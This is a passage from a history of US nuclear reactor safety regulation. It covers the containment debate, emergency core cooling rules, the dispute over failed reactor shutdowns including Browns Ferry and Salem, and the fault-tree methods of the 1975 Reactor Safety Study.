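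General Electric also wanted the AEC to replace deterministic analysis with probabilistic analysis. It argued that engineers could get more safety for the same money if they studied a range of accidents and spent the most on preventing the most likely paths to disaster. It also pointed out that the AEC's postulated accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. This was a fair criticism of a method that concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe. But the company had already tried for more than ten years to calculate such probabilities for the Hanford reactors, without success, and it had a commercial interest in relaxing containment requirements. Its vice president James Young suggested to Seaborg that better accident prevention might allow "compensating adjustments" in the equipment that limited an accident's effects.

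Clifford Beck replied for the regulators that General Electric had overlooked the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". Extra pumps all do the same job, and whatever stops one may stop the others. A concrete building has a different job, which is to hold radioactive material that has already escaped from the fuel, and it does not have to start up in an emergency. Beck told the commissioners that plants needed both kinds of protection until the chance of a major accident was negligible.

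Beck's argument was strongest for accidents in which only part of the core melted or operators restored cooling before the fuel left the vessel. It was weaker for a complete meltdown in a large reactor, because the building's survival then depended on the pumps. A building that could hold a molten core would have made the two layers independent again, but nobody had a proven design for one. General Electric's plan had a similar weakness. Raymond Fraley, the executive secretary of the ACRS, wrote in 1967 that nobody had fully tested reactor safety systems under the conditions of a major accident, and that it was hard to say "just how much margin, if any, exists".

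### The Ergen report

The AEC's task force began work in October 1966 under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge. Of the other eleven members, six came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. Ergen warned the ACRS that, with this membership, the report might be "too optimistic".

The task force published its report a year later, ten months behind schedule. It concluded that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain that existing containment buildings would hold. This was the first official public statement that a loss of coolant could lead to a breach of containment. But the task force found that the AEC could place "sufficient reliance" on existing emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown. It recommended more research on cooling and higher standards for pipes, pumps and valves, but only a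 "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could handle a molten core.

Ergen and a minority of the members thought that many of the conclusions were judgments rather than established facts. They considered writing a dissenting statement but dropped the idea when the others agreed to revise the text. The AEC's staff thought the report was too confident because the existing test data did not adequately show that the cooling would work. The ACRS complained that the task force had said little about the design changes it had asked for. The AEC published the report with a press release that gave no indication of the report's contents.

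The AEC rejected General Electric's request to relax containment requirements, but it accepted the company's view that safety now depended mainly on emergency cooling. In the AEC's largest safety experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) in Idaho, the experimenters had planned to let a small reactor lose its coolant and melt. The AEC changed the experiment to test whether emergency cooling could save the reactor. The Atomic Industrial Forum saw no need for research on extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

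After the change, in June 1968, the ACRS accepted Consolidated Edison's argument that the core catcher at Indian Point 2 was not essential, and the company said it would stop building it. *Summary of 98th ACRS Meeting* (McKinley, 1968) gives the estimated cost as about $750,000.

Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that nuclear experts could once argue that containment would hold the radioactivity in every case, so even the worst accident would not harm the public. After 1966 they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely. In Weinberg's words, reactor safety "became 'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic'".

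Weinberg was right that the argument for safety had changed, but the AEC's method changed much less. Its reviewers still used deterministic analysis, though they now relied more heavily on the claim that emergency cooling would almost never fail. Nobody had a sound estimate of how often it would fail.

### The General Design Criteria

Meanwhile, the AEC was writing its first general list of what a reactor design had to achieve. The staff had judged each plant individually, but orders were increasing and companies wanted to know what the AEC expected. The AEC published 27 draft criteria in November 1965. It rewrote them after the meltdown debate, and the July 1967 version had 70. Many of the additions dealt with vessel failure, loss of coolant and emergency cooling. One called for two separate emergency cooling systems, each able to provide "abundant" cooling by itself.

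The AEC weakened its wording on containment. Wellock writes that the 1965 draft required the containment to survive even a complete failure of the emergency cooling, while the 1967 version required only a "substantial margin" to allow for such a failure. Walker describes the same change but places the stricter wording in an early draft of the 1967 version, where the ACRS had promoted it, and says it was dropped because no existing design could meet it. The AEC could have kept the requirement and limited the size of new reactors until a design met it, but utilities were then ordering large plants in record numbers.

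The criteria set goals and left the methods to the designer. Stephen Hanauer, then a member of the ACRS, called them "pious platitudes" that would bring "no quantum jump in safety", though he saw no great harm in them. Companies objected that words such as "appropriate" and "considerable" could mean almost anything. Westinghouse suggested changes to 68 of the 70 criteria. The AEC issued a shorter list of 55 in February 1971.

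### What the single-failure criterion covers

The rule with the clearest practical effect was the single-failure criterion, which requires that a safety system still be able to do its job after any one of its parts fails. The 1965 draft applied this test to the systems that shut the reactor down. In 1967 the AEC defined it more clearly and extended it to electric power, the removal of decay heat, and the cooling of the core and containment. Indian Point 2 had already followed the same principle, with three emergency diesel generators where two would be enough.

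A hypothetical plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone. Both draw water from a tank through the same valve. A reviewer tests the design by assuming that each part fails in turn. If either pump breaks, the other cools the core. But if the valve sticks shut, neither pump gets water. The design therefore fails the test, and the company must give each pump its own valve and water supply.

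The corrected design passes, but the reviewer still does not know how reliable it is. If the two pump lines fail independently, and each fails once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. If each failed once in five, both would fail together once in 25, and the design would still pass. The test also does not cover a shared cause that disables both lines. The AEC's staff acknowledged this gap in 1971, saying it had not yet developed requirements for failures that could defeat redundant systems.

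A reviewer who applies the criterion also assumes that water from a working pump will reach the fuel. Experiments in Idaho soon cast doubt on this assumption.

### The tests of 1970 and 1971

LOFT should have answered the question, but it was years late. In 1967 the contractor, Phillips Petroleum, planned to run the first tests with a nuclear core in 1971. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect the main nuclear tests before late 1974. The change of purpose had forced a redesign, the AEC was dissatisfied with Phillips's management, and officials insisted on strict manufacturing standards for the test reactor. The AEC was also moving money to breeder reactors, and its annual spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million.

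The federal budget office had asked why the AEC needed more safety research when it was licensing so many plants as safe. The AEC answered that a construction permit was not a license to operate and that it had to settle many questions before the plants could run. Two-step licensing gave the AEC a reason to do the research, but as LOFT was delayed, more plants neared completion with those questions still unanswered.

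In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests to prepare for LOFT. They heated a model core with electricity, let the water escape through a simulated pipe break and then injected emergency coolant. High steam pressure kept the coolant out of the core. About 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break, and the researchers reported "little or no cooling".

The model differed too much from a power reactor for the tests to show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four, so the emergency water had fewer routes to the core. But the researchers had not expected the result, which meant that the methods for predicting emergency cooling were less reliable than engineers had thought.

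Researchers at Oak Ridge found a second problem early in 1971. Fuel cladding that gets hot enough in steam becomes brittle, and if it shatters, the core can collapse into a heap that water cannot cool. Manufacturers said the cladding would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees or 35 minutes at 1,950. The hot cladding could also swell by more than 100 percent, not the 60 percent industry tests had suggested, and so block the flow of water between the rods.

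The AEC set up another task force, led by Hanauer, now its technical adviser, and tried to keep the test results from the public. Hanauer discovered that technicians had dismantled the Idaho test model to build a better one and that there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers who supported LOFT at the site were about to lose their jobs. The *Washington Post* reported the failed tests on its front page on May 26, 1971.

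Less than four weeks later, before Hanauer's group had finished its work, the AEC issued interim criteria. A company had to show by calculation that its cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees after a pipe break and that no more than 1 percent of it would react with steam or water. For pressurized-water reactors, it also had to assume that all the emergency coolant injected while the original coolant was still rushing out would be lost. This was a sensible response to the Idaho results. Some plants would have to reduce their peak power by 2 to 8 percent to comply.

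Walker concludes that the AEC hurried for mainly political reasons. Congress was about to hold hearings on licensing, more than fifty applications were waiting, and the boards that ruled on them needed reassurance. The boards were not reassured, and in December 1971 the one considering an operating license for Indian Point 2 said it did not have enough information to grant it.

### The hearings and the rule

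In January 1972 the AEC opened a public hearing on the interim criteria. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees, according to *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974). The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), Daniel Ford, one of the coalition's leading figures, had studied economics at Harvard and was in his twenties. His coauthor, Henry Kendall, was a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

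The hearing made public a disagreement the AEC had kept to itself. Some members of Hanauer's task force had thought the computer programs that predicted emergency cooling were ambiguous and unproven. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, had told the AEC that his staff doubted whether a limit of 2,300 degrees would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. Two specialists on the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, testified against the criteria their agency was defending. Opponents accused the AEC of stifling dissent among its staff, and Wellock writes that the agency came across as a zealous promoter of nuclear power with little commitment to safety.

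The dissenters did not show that the plants were unsafe, and most of Hanauer's group thought the designs were conservative. But the AEC had presented the interim criteria as a cautious engineering judgment without revealing how far its own experts disagreed. Outsiders could not tell how much confidence the criteria deserved until they could question those experts in public.

The AEC announced its final rule in December 1973 and published it the next month. The calculated temperature of the cladding could not exceed 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, 100 degrees below the interim limit and 500 below the figure manufacturers had defended. Steam could not oxidize more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. This second limit was necessary because, as the Oak Ridge tests had shown, cladding can become brittle at a lower temperature if it stays hot long enough. The reaction between steam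 and cladding could produce no more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core also had to keep a shape that water could cool, and the cooling had to continue for as long as the fuel needed it.

The AEC also prescribed how to do the calculation. Companies had to assume 20 percent more decay heat than the standard figure and the most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling equipment. The rule was still deterministic. Companies met it with a computer calculation because nobody had yet tested emergency cooling in a reactor that had lost its coolant. LOFT ran its first such test with a nuclear core in December 1978. The cladding stayed much cooler than the licensing calculations would have predicted.

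## The dispute over failed shutdown, 1969 to 1984

Engineers size emergency cooling for the heat that remains after a reactor's chain reaction has stopped, so the pumps cannot remove enough heat from a reactor that is still running. In February 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, warned that reactors would fail to shut down far more often than the industry believed. Regulators and manufacturers argued about this for the next fifteen years.

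### An ordinary disturbance and no shutdown

A scram is the rapid insertion of a reactor's control rods. Reactors need one fairly often, because pumps stop, valves close by mistake and power lines fail. Engineers call these expected disturbances anticipated transients. If the rods then fail to enter the core, the event is an anticipated transient without scram.

One such disturbance is a loss of feedwater, the water that a pressurized-water reactor's steam generators boil to carry away heat. Normally the protection system detects the problem and cuts the current to the magnets holding up the rods, which fall into the core. If the rods stay up, the reactor keeps producing heat while the steam generators boil dry, generally in less than two minutes, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003). The coolant then expands, and its pressure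 climbs from about 2,250 pounds per square inch to between 3,500 and 4,000, depending on the manufacturer. NRC staff considered anything above 3,200 unacceptable because the pressure might deform the valves that let in emergency water, and the core could then boil dry and melt.

In a boiling-water reactor, the steam would pour into a large pool of water in the containment. Once the pool was too hot to condense any more steam, the pressure could break the containment while the core was still intact.

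### Epler's estimate and General Electric's

Epler assumed that each reactor had one such disturbance a year and that shutdown systems failed once in a thousand demands, a demand being any occasion on which the system has to work. For a country with 1,000 reactors, this gives

1 disturbance per reactor-year × 1/1,000 × 1,000 reactors = 1 failed shutdown a year

He thought the AEC's decisions after the meltdown debate of 1966 made this especially serious. He argued that the industry had "placed the entire burden of protecting the public on the reactor shutdown system" by not designing plants to withstand a melted core.

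The ACRS already had doubts about these systems. In 1966 and 1967 Stephen Hanauer, then a member, urged designers to separate the instruments that controlled a reactor from those that shut it down. A failure in shared instruments had caused an accident at an experimental reactor in Idaho in 1958. *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* (Lochbaum, 2015) reports that in December 1967 the committee called the existing design of the protection system "unsatisfactory".

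All four American reactor manufacturers replied that a failed shutdown was not a credible event. General Electric put the chance at 2.4 × 10^-15 per demand. By Epler's formula, that meant one failed shutdown in about 400 billion years across 1,000 reactors. Hanauer called the estimate "nonsense" and told his superiors at the AEC that the company was using "fake probabilities". Wellock reports that experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

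### Failures with a shared cause

Epler's estimate was about 400 billion times General Electric's, mainly because he allowed for common-cause failures. Suppose that a shutdown system has two channels, either of which can stop the reactor, and that each fails once in a thousand demands. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables the other channel too, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect. These shared failures happen once in 10,000 demands. The remaining failures are independent, so the total is

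0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.0001, or about one in 10,000

The shared tenth makes the system a hundred times less reliable, and additional channels barely help.

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures disable every channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 trillion | About 1 in 10,000 |

Five independent channels give a figure about as small as General Electric's, but a realistic figure depends almost entirely on the shared fraction. If that fraction were 1 percent instead of 10, two channels would fail together about once in 90,000 demands. Nobody could measure the fraction, however, because whole shutdown systems failed so rarely.

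In at least one case, a shared fault disabled all of a reactor's shutdown relays. Workers discovered it in 1963 at the Kahl reactor in West Germany. According to the NRC staff report *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), the plant had replaced all its relays with a new set, and the system passed its test before the reactor restarted. But the relay maker had moved its factory, and the new factory had not baked a protective coating for long enough. During operation, heat from the relay coils hardened the coating and glued the contacts shut. The designers had made the relays "fail-safe", so that a loss of power would open them and shut down the reactor, but the glued contacts stayed closed even when the power was cut.

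The defect took about two weeks of operation to appear, so the test after installation could not have caught it. A later routine test did, and no disturbance had required a shutdown in the meantime. General Electric had supplied the system's design and components. The same defect disabled some relays at its Monticello plant in Minnesota, where workers found it before the reactor started up. The NRC's staff thought relays of a different make, or ones that operated differently, would probably have prevented the failure at Kahl.

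The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, left Kahl out of its statistics because the manufacturer had since corrected the process. The staff answered with the example of a system that has ten possible shared failures, each occurring on average once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them will probably occur within the first thousand reactor-years, and correcting it removes only a tenth of the risk. In a very reliable system, most of the possible failures have not happened yet, and nobody knows how many there are.

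### Goals that nobody could check

To decide whether a failed shutdown was likely enough to matter, the AEC's staff had to say how rare a major accident should be. WASH-1270, their report of September 1973, set an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million reactor-years, or 10^-6 per reactor-year. Teller's committee had named the same odds in 1950, and the NRC's staff later called the figure's origin "unclear". Because many sequences of events can lead to a major accident, the AEC's staff allowed any one of them, including a failed shutdown, only a tenth of that rate, or 10^-7.

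By the 3/n calculation, confirming a rate of 10^-7 per reactor-year with 95 percent confidence would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident. Regular tests of the shutdown system supply evidence faster, but still far too slowly. The NRC staff calculated that even with monthly tests, showing that a system failed no more than once in a million demands would take 250,000 reactor-years without a failure. In 1978 they had data from about 700 relevant reactor-years, including the failure at Kahl. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, compares the goal to a speed limit on a road where nobody has a speedometer or a radar gun.

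The two sides also disagreed about which experience to count. The institute counted about 110,000 demands with no failures, but it had estimated some 75,000 of these from shutdowns on naval reactors, whose records were secret. The staff excluded the naval reactors and included Kahl. At the same level of confidence, the staff's estimate of the failure rate was nearly forty times the institute's.

Even so, the gap had narrowed greatly since 1969. In a summary dated September 1978, General Electric put the chance that its existing shutdown system would fail at 0.8 × 10^-6 per demand, more than 300 million times its earlier figure. The NRC's staff used 3 × 10^-5 and found that serious disturbances occurred about six times a year at each reactor, more often than Epler had assumed. Multiplying the staff's two figures gives roughly 2 × 10^-4 failed shutdowns per reactor-year, or one every fifty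 years in a country with 100 reactors.

By then the staff had relaxed their goal for failed shutdowns to 10^-6, but the frequency they estimated was still 200 times higher than that. The institute expected only three serious disturbances a year, but multiplying that by its own estimate of how often shutdown would fail still gives about nine times the goal. The staff could therefore have justified some action without first settling whose statistics were right. The industry maintained that the problem was negligible. In 1977 the institute's journal published an article called "ATWS—Impact of a Nonproblem". ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", the technical name for this kind of accident.

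In WASH-1270 the staff had proposed to assume that the shutdown had failed and require the plant to survive it, just as reviewers assumed a broken pipe. For plants whose owners applied after October 1976, the staff also wanted a second shutdown system of a different kind, but they later dropped that requirement because they decided that equipment to limit the consequences would be enough. Their approach required agreement that a failed shutdown was likely enough to assume, though not an exact failure rate. The manufacturers cited their very low estimates to argue that such a failure was too unlikely to assume, and the AEC and NRC went on issuing construction permits without requiring the equipment.

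### Browns Ferry, 1980

On June 28, 1980, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were shutting down Unit 3, a boiling-water reactor, for planned work. They reduced power to 35 percent and pressed the two scram buttons. Of the 185 control rods, 76 did not go all the way in. According to Lochbaum, a second attempt left 59 rods partly out and a third left 47. All the rods were in after the fourth attempt, nearly fifteen minutes after the first.

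Each rod at Browns Ferry was moved by its own water-driven piston, which pushed water out into one of two large pipes. Each pipe served about half the rods. Investigators never proved the cause, but the usual explanation is that one pipe had failed to drain and was already partly full. When it filled, its rods stopped because their pistons could no longer push water out. Some water drained between attempts, so the rods moved a little farther each time.

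Three manufacturers had argued in the 1970s that rod mechanisms would almost never jam together, because small differences between them would make them wear out at different times. The NRC's staff had been less confident, but they wrote in 1978 that no failure of rods or drives had come "anywhere close" to preventing a shutdown. At Browns Ferry, half of the mechanisms depended on one drain, so they could fail together without wearing out at the same time.

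The failure did not become an accident. The reactor was at about a third of full power and no disturbance had cut off its cooling, so the operators had time to try again. More than half the rods had also gone in on the first attempt. The staff had thought that half would almost certainly be enough to limit the pressure, though this depended on where the rods were. At Browns Ferry, most of the rods still out were on one side of the core, where the chain reaction continued.

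### Salem, 1983

On February 25, 1983, the water in a steam generator fell too low while operators were starting up Unit 1 at Salem, a pressurized-water plant in New Jersey. The protection system correctly signaled two circuit breakers to open. The design met the single-failure criterion because opening either breaker would have dropped all the rods, but both stuck closed. The operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 to 30 seconds later.

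The next day NRC inspectors found that both breakers had also failed on February 22. The operators had shut the reactor down by hand that time too, then restarted it without noticing that the automatic system had not worked. Poor maintenance had let the lubricant in the breakers harden and jam the moving parts. Workers had also swapped parts between breakers, although the parts did not always fit.

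The reactor was at low power on February 25, and the operators were already standing at the right control panel. At full power, according to the NRC, the pressure in a Westinghouse plant like Salem could exceed the acceptable limit within 100 seconds if nobody acted. The pressure in a plant built by Combustion Engineering could exceed it in 47 seconds.

### The rule of 1984

The NRC's staff had been moving toward a rule before either failure. The fourth volume of the NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (March 1980) proposed phased improvements. In November 1981 the commission asked for comments on three versions of the rule. The staff wanted to evaluate each reactor individually. Joseph Hendrie, a former chairman of the NRC, wanted companies to run programs to keep their shutdown systems reliable. A group of utilities proposed a fixed list of equipment for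 each type of reactor. Most of the comments came from utilities, and the most common was that no rule was needed.

The final rule, issued in June 1984, largely followed the utilities' approach. As the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* sets out, it had different requirements for different reactors:

- Every pressurized-water reactor needed separate equipment to start the backup feedwater pumps and stop the turbine automatically.
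- Those built by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also needed a second, different system for cutting the power to the rods.
- Every boiling-water reactor needed a second set of signals and valves to insert the rods, automatic shutoff of the pumps that circulate water through the core, and a system to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons.

The extra signals and valves in boiling-water reactors moved the same rods, so they would not have emptied the full pipe at Browns Ferry. Boron could have stopped that reactor without the rods. The rule did not require Westinghouse plants to install a second shutdown system, although Salem was one of them and the staff had proposed the requirement after the failure there. Westinghouse plants generally had larger relief valves and could better withstand the rise in pressure.

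The staff based the rule on calculation, experience and judgment. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983), the staff's paper to the commissioners, described "a combination of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) techniques and engineering judgment". The staff used the calculations mainly to compare the cost of each change with the risk it would remove. The whole package was estimated to cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant. The two failures at Salem made the staff hurry and also led them to revise their figures. They put the failure rate for Westinghouse plants at 2 × 10^-4 per demand, which is within the range that outside experts had given years earlier. They then reduced it to 3 × 10^-5 because they expected the plants to modify their breakers and maintain them better, although nobody had yet measured that improvement.

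By 1983 the staff had also loosened their goal a hundredfold since 1973, from no more than one dangerous failed shutdown in 10 million reactor-years to no more than one in 100,000. The definitions of a dangerous event differed somewhat, but the change suggests that the goal was partly a judgment about what plants could achieve at a reasonable cost.

Lochbaum argues that the rule came too late to matter much, since the NRC had already ordered plants to correct the faults found at Browns Ferry and Salem. He attributes the later fall in emergency shutdowns to plants working out their early problems. The NRC judged the rule effective in its 2003 review, but part of the improvement it counted came from this fall in shutdowns. Automatic shutdowns dropped from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to one every two years after 1997. No American shutdown system had failed completely since 1984, but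 the NRC could only estimate the chance of failure at between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 560,000 per demand. It said that narrowing the range would take many more years of operation.

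## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400)

The AEC's staff had set a goal of no more than one major accident in a million reactor-years, but they had no sound estimate of how many to expect. In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan a study that would produce such an estimate. Hanauer had spent years rejecting calculations of this kind. According to Wellock, he asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

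The Reactor Safety Study (document number WASH-1400) took three years and was the first probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear power plant.

### Fault trees, Farmer and Starr

General Electric had failed to calculate accident probabilities at Hanford partly because its engineers and statisticians had no shared way to describe how a complicated system fails. In 1962 Bell Laboratories developed one, the fault tree, for the Minuteman missile program. An analyst writes an unwanted event, such as an accidental missile launch, at the top of a page and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Bell demonstrated the method in 1963 with a household water heater.

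Engineers soon applied fault trees to reactors for satellites, to Hanford and to civilian plants. They used the trees mostly to compare designs, because the overall probabilities were still doubtful. NASA had similar trouble and was giving up the method at about the time the nuclear industry took it up. Bartel notes that this gave critics of nuclear power a ready argument. But Rasmussen had faster computers than General Electric had used in the 1950s, and a growing record of how often pumps and valves failed.

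F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, had proposed a use for such numbers in 1967. Reviewers had to class every accident as either credible or incredible, and Farmer thought the distinction arbitrary. He wanted to plot the whole range of accidents on a graph, by likelihood and by how much radioactive iodine they would release, and to require designers to keep them all below a line. A line of constant risk would have required an accident that released ten times as much iodine to be a tenth as likely. Farmer bent the line so that the largest accidents had to be less likely still, because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

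Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, extended the idea to other technologies in 1969. Using statistics on accidents and disease, he compared the risks and benefits of each technology to find what level of risk society already accepted. By his calculations, nuclear power was safer than almost anything else, and he thought publishing such comparisons would win over a public he considered irrationally anxious. But deaths from reactor accidents had to be estimated, unlike those from cars and disease, which were counted. Later researchers also found that people's willingness to accept a risk depended on factors besides its size, such as whether they trusted the experts who measured it.

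### Why the AEC needed a new study

The AEC planned to spend about $200,000 on the new study it had promised Senator Gravel in 1970, and to assign a few staff members to it. The regulatory staff were busy with dozens of license applications and made no progress on the study in 1971.

Meanwhile, the AEC was losing its freedom to decide alone which accidents mattered. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in January 1970, required federal agencies to write statements describing the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC left the worst accidents, which it called Class 9, out of its statements because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted better support for that figure than the AEC's own judgment. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the AEC had to consider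 a wider range of hazards in its statements.

President Nixon then appointed commissioners from outside the nuclear establishment, including the economist James Schlesinger as chairman and the biologist Dixy Lee Ray. They were more open to new methods. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was also losing its monopoly on nuclear power as other committees took an interest and some members proposed breaking up the AEC. Saul Levine, an AEC employee on loan to the Joint Committee, suggested that the committee regain the initiative by requesting a study of accident probabilities and consequences. The 1972 public hearing on emergency cooling added to the pressure.

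The AEC therefore had several reasons to want a study, most of them concerning its own reputation. According to Tom Murley, a staff member who kept notes of the meetings, general manager R. E. Hollingsworth hoped the study would "bury WASH-740", the 1957 Brookhaven report. Schlesinger expected it to show that existing designs were far more cautious than necessary. Levine, who became the study's full-time staff director, was more interested in using it to settle technical disputes, such as the one over failed shutdown.

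### The quarrel over consequences

Rasmussen warned Hanauer that the results would be imprecise. Hanauer replied that they might have to "learn by trying". But he wanted the study to estimate both probabilities and consequences, because consequences alone would amount to another Brookhaven report.

Commissioner James Ramey had helped manage the Brookhaven update and did not want to repeat the experience. He opposed any work on consequences until Rasmussen had produced convincing probabilities. The nuclear industry asked why anyone should study consequences if the probabilities turned out to be low. At first the commission gave way and described the project as a study of probabilities with an "exploration of implications". Ramey also had a section added comparing reactors with cars, airplanes and elevators.

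The obvious answer to the industry's question was that a probability alone could not show that reactors were safe, because whether an accident is rare enough depends on how many people it would hurt. Ray made a more practical point in January 1973. If Rasmussen did not estimate the consequences, she said, somebody else could combine his probabilities with the Brookhaven figures. Ramey was unmoved. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said.

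Outside events weakened his position. The AEC learned that the Environmental Protection Agency was preparing its own risk study, which would propose a version of Farmer's curve as a safety standard. Myron Cherry, a lawyer for opponents of nuclear power, threatened to sue for the Brookhaven update. The AEC's leaders decided they would have to release it, so its estimate of 45,000 deaths would soon become public whatever Rasmussen did.

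At the end of May 1973, Rasmussen told the commissioners that he roughly estimated a core melt with serious health effects would occur about once in a million reactor-years, and a worst case of 1,400 early deaths about once in 10 billion years. Ramey finally agreed to the full study and left the commission a month later.

Rasmussen had based these figures on the chance that a reactor vessel would burst, and his team had done little work on fault trees. The commissioners therefore heard a reassuring answer before the study had produced one, and then approved the study. In September Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected the results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC began to write in its environmental statements that the study would deal with Class 9 accidents. The final report described the study as independent and said that the AEC had given it only a general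 charter. That may be true of the calculations, but the commissioners had argued for a year about what the study should cover and had publicly vouched for its usefulness before it was finished.

### From a small leak to a melted core

About 60 people, including fault-tree specialists from Boeing, worked on the study, which cost about $4 million. They examined two plants in detail. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) identifies these as Surry, a pressurized-water plant in Virginia, and Peach Bottom, a boiling-water plant in Pennsylvania.

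The team combined fault trees with event trees, which run in the opposite direction. An event tree starts with one failure and follows it forward, branching each time a safety system works or fails. Fault trees supply the probability of each branch. The example below follows a small coolant leak in a pressurized-water reactor, with invented numbers and far fewer branches than the study had.

Suppose a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two high-pressure pumps should start automatically and inject water from a tank, and either pump can keep the core covered. After some hours the tank runs low, and the operators have to switch the pumps to the water that has collected on the containment floor. If either step fails, the core melts. Sprays in the containment should then wash radioactive material out of the air, and if they fail too, more of it escapes.

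To find how often the first step fails, the analyst builds a fault tree with "no water from the pumps" at the top. The analyst lists four possible causes beneath it, any one of which would be enough to stop the water.

| Cause | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail for separate reasons | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One shared defect disables both pumps | Single event | 0.001 |
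| Workers leave the valves of both pumps shut after a test | Single event | 0.001 |
| The automatic signal fails, and the operators do not start the pumps by hand | 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Any of these | Sum | 0.0022 |

Analysts call the first and last rows "and" gates because two things must both happen, so they multiply the probabilities. The four causes together form an "or" gate, so analysts add their probabilities. Adding is slightly inaccurate because two causes could occur at once, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are this small.

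The pumps would pass the single-failure criterion, but shared defects and forgotten valves account for about 90 percent of the total, compared with less than 5 percent for the separate breakdowns that a second pump guards against.

Suppose also that the operators fail to make the later switch once in 200 attempts and the sprays fail once in 100. The event tree then has five outcomes.

| Pumps inject water | Operators make the switch | Sprays work | Result | Frequency, per reactor-year |
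|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | Core stays cool | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Core melts, smaller release | 1 in 200,000 |
| Yes | No | No | Core melts, larger release | 1 in 20 million |
| No | No effect | Yes | Core melts, smaller release | 1 in 460,000 |
| No | No effect | No | Core melts, larger release | 1 in 45 million |

The fourth row, for example, is 0.001 × 0.0022 × 0.99, or about 2.2 × 10^-6. Together, the four melting sequences would melt a core about once in 140,000 reactor-years, and the two with the larger release would do so about once in 14 million. If large pipes broke a tenth as often as small ones, and the equipment failed at the same rates, large breaks would melt the core only a tenth as often, so a deterministic reviewer who studied only the large break because it was more violent would have missed most of the danger.

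These trees leave out electric power, which is a serious omission. A total loss of power would stop the pumps and the sprays together. If that happened in one leak out of 1,000, melting would be only about 14 percent more frequent, but the larger release would be about 15 times as frequent. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that it could not prove it had found every important sequence. It argued that a systematic search was unlikely to have missed much, because a large release required melted fuel and engineers knew the ways fuel could melt.

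The team then calculated the harm from 140,000 combinations of release, weather and number of people downwind. It used weather records and census data from reactor sites, and assumed that many people would leave in time. The team tried to use realistic values throughout because it wanted to estimate the risk rather than an upper limit on it.

### What the study found

The AEC published a draft of the study in August 1974. Later that year, Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act, which separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion and abolished the AEC, effective January 19, 1975. The NRC took over the unfinished study and published the final report that October.

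In the draft, Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt once in 17,000 reactor-years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated once in 20,000. With the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980, the final estimate implied a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year, or about 1 in 7 over thirty years.

| Outcome | Estimated chance, per reactor-year |
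|---|---|
| The core melts | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10 or more people die soon afterward | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300, the most in any case calculated | About 1 in 1 billion |

Wellock writes that the draft "broke the spell" of the one-in-a-million figure, which officials had used loosely, sometimes for any core melt and sometimes for an accident that harmed many people. Rasmussen's team estimated that a core melt was 50 times more likely than that figure, but that an accident killing ten or more people within a year or so was less likely. According to the study, only about one core melt in 150 would kill that many people in that time, whereas the AEC had treated the two as nearly the same event.

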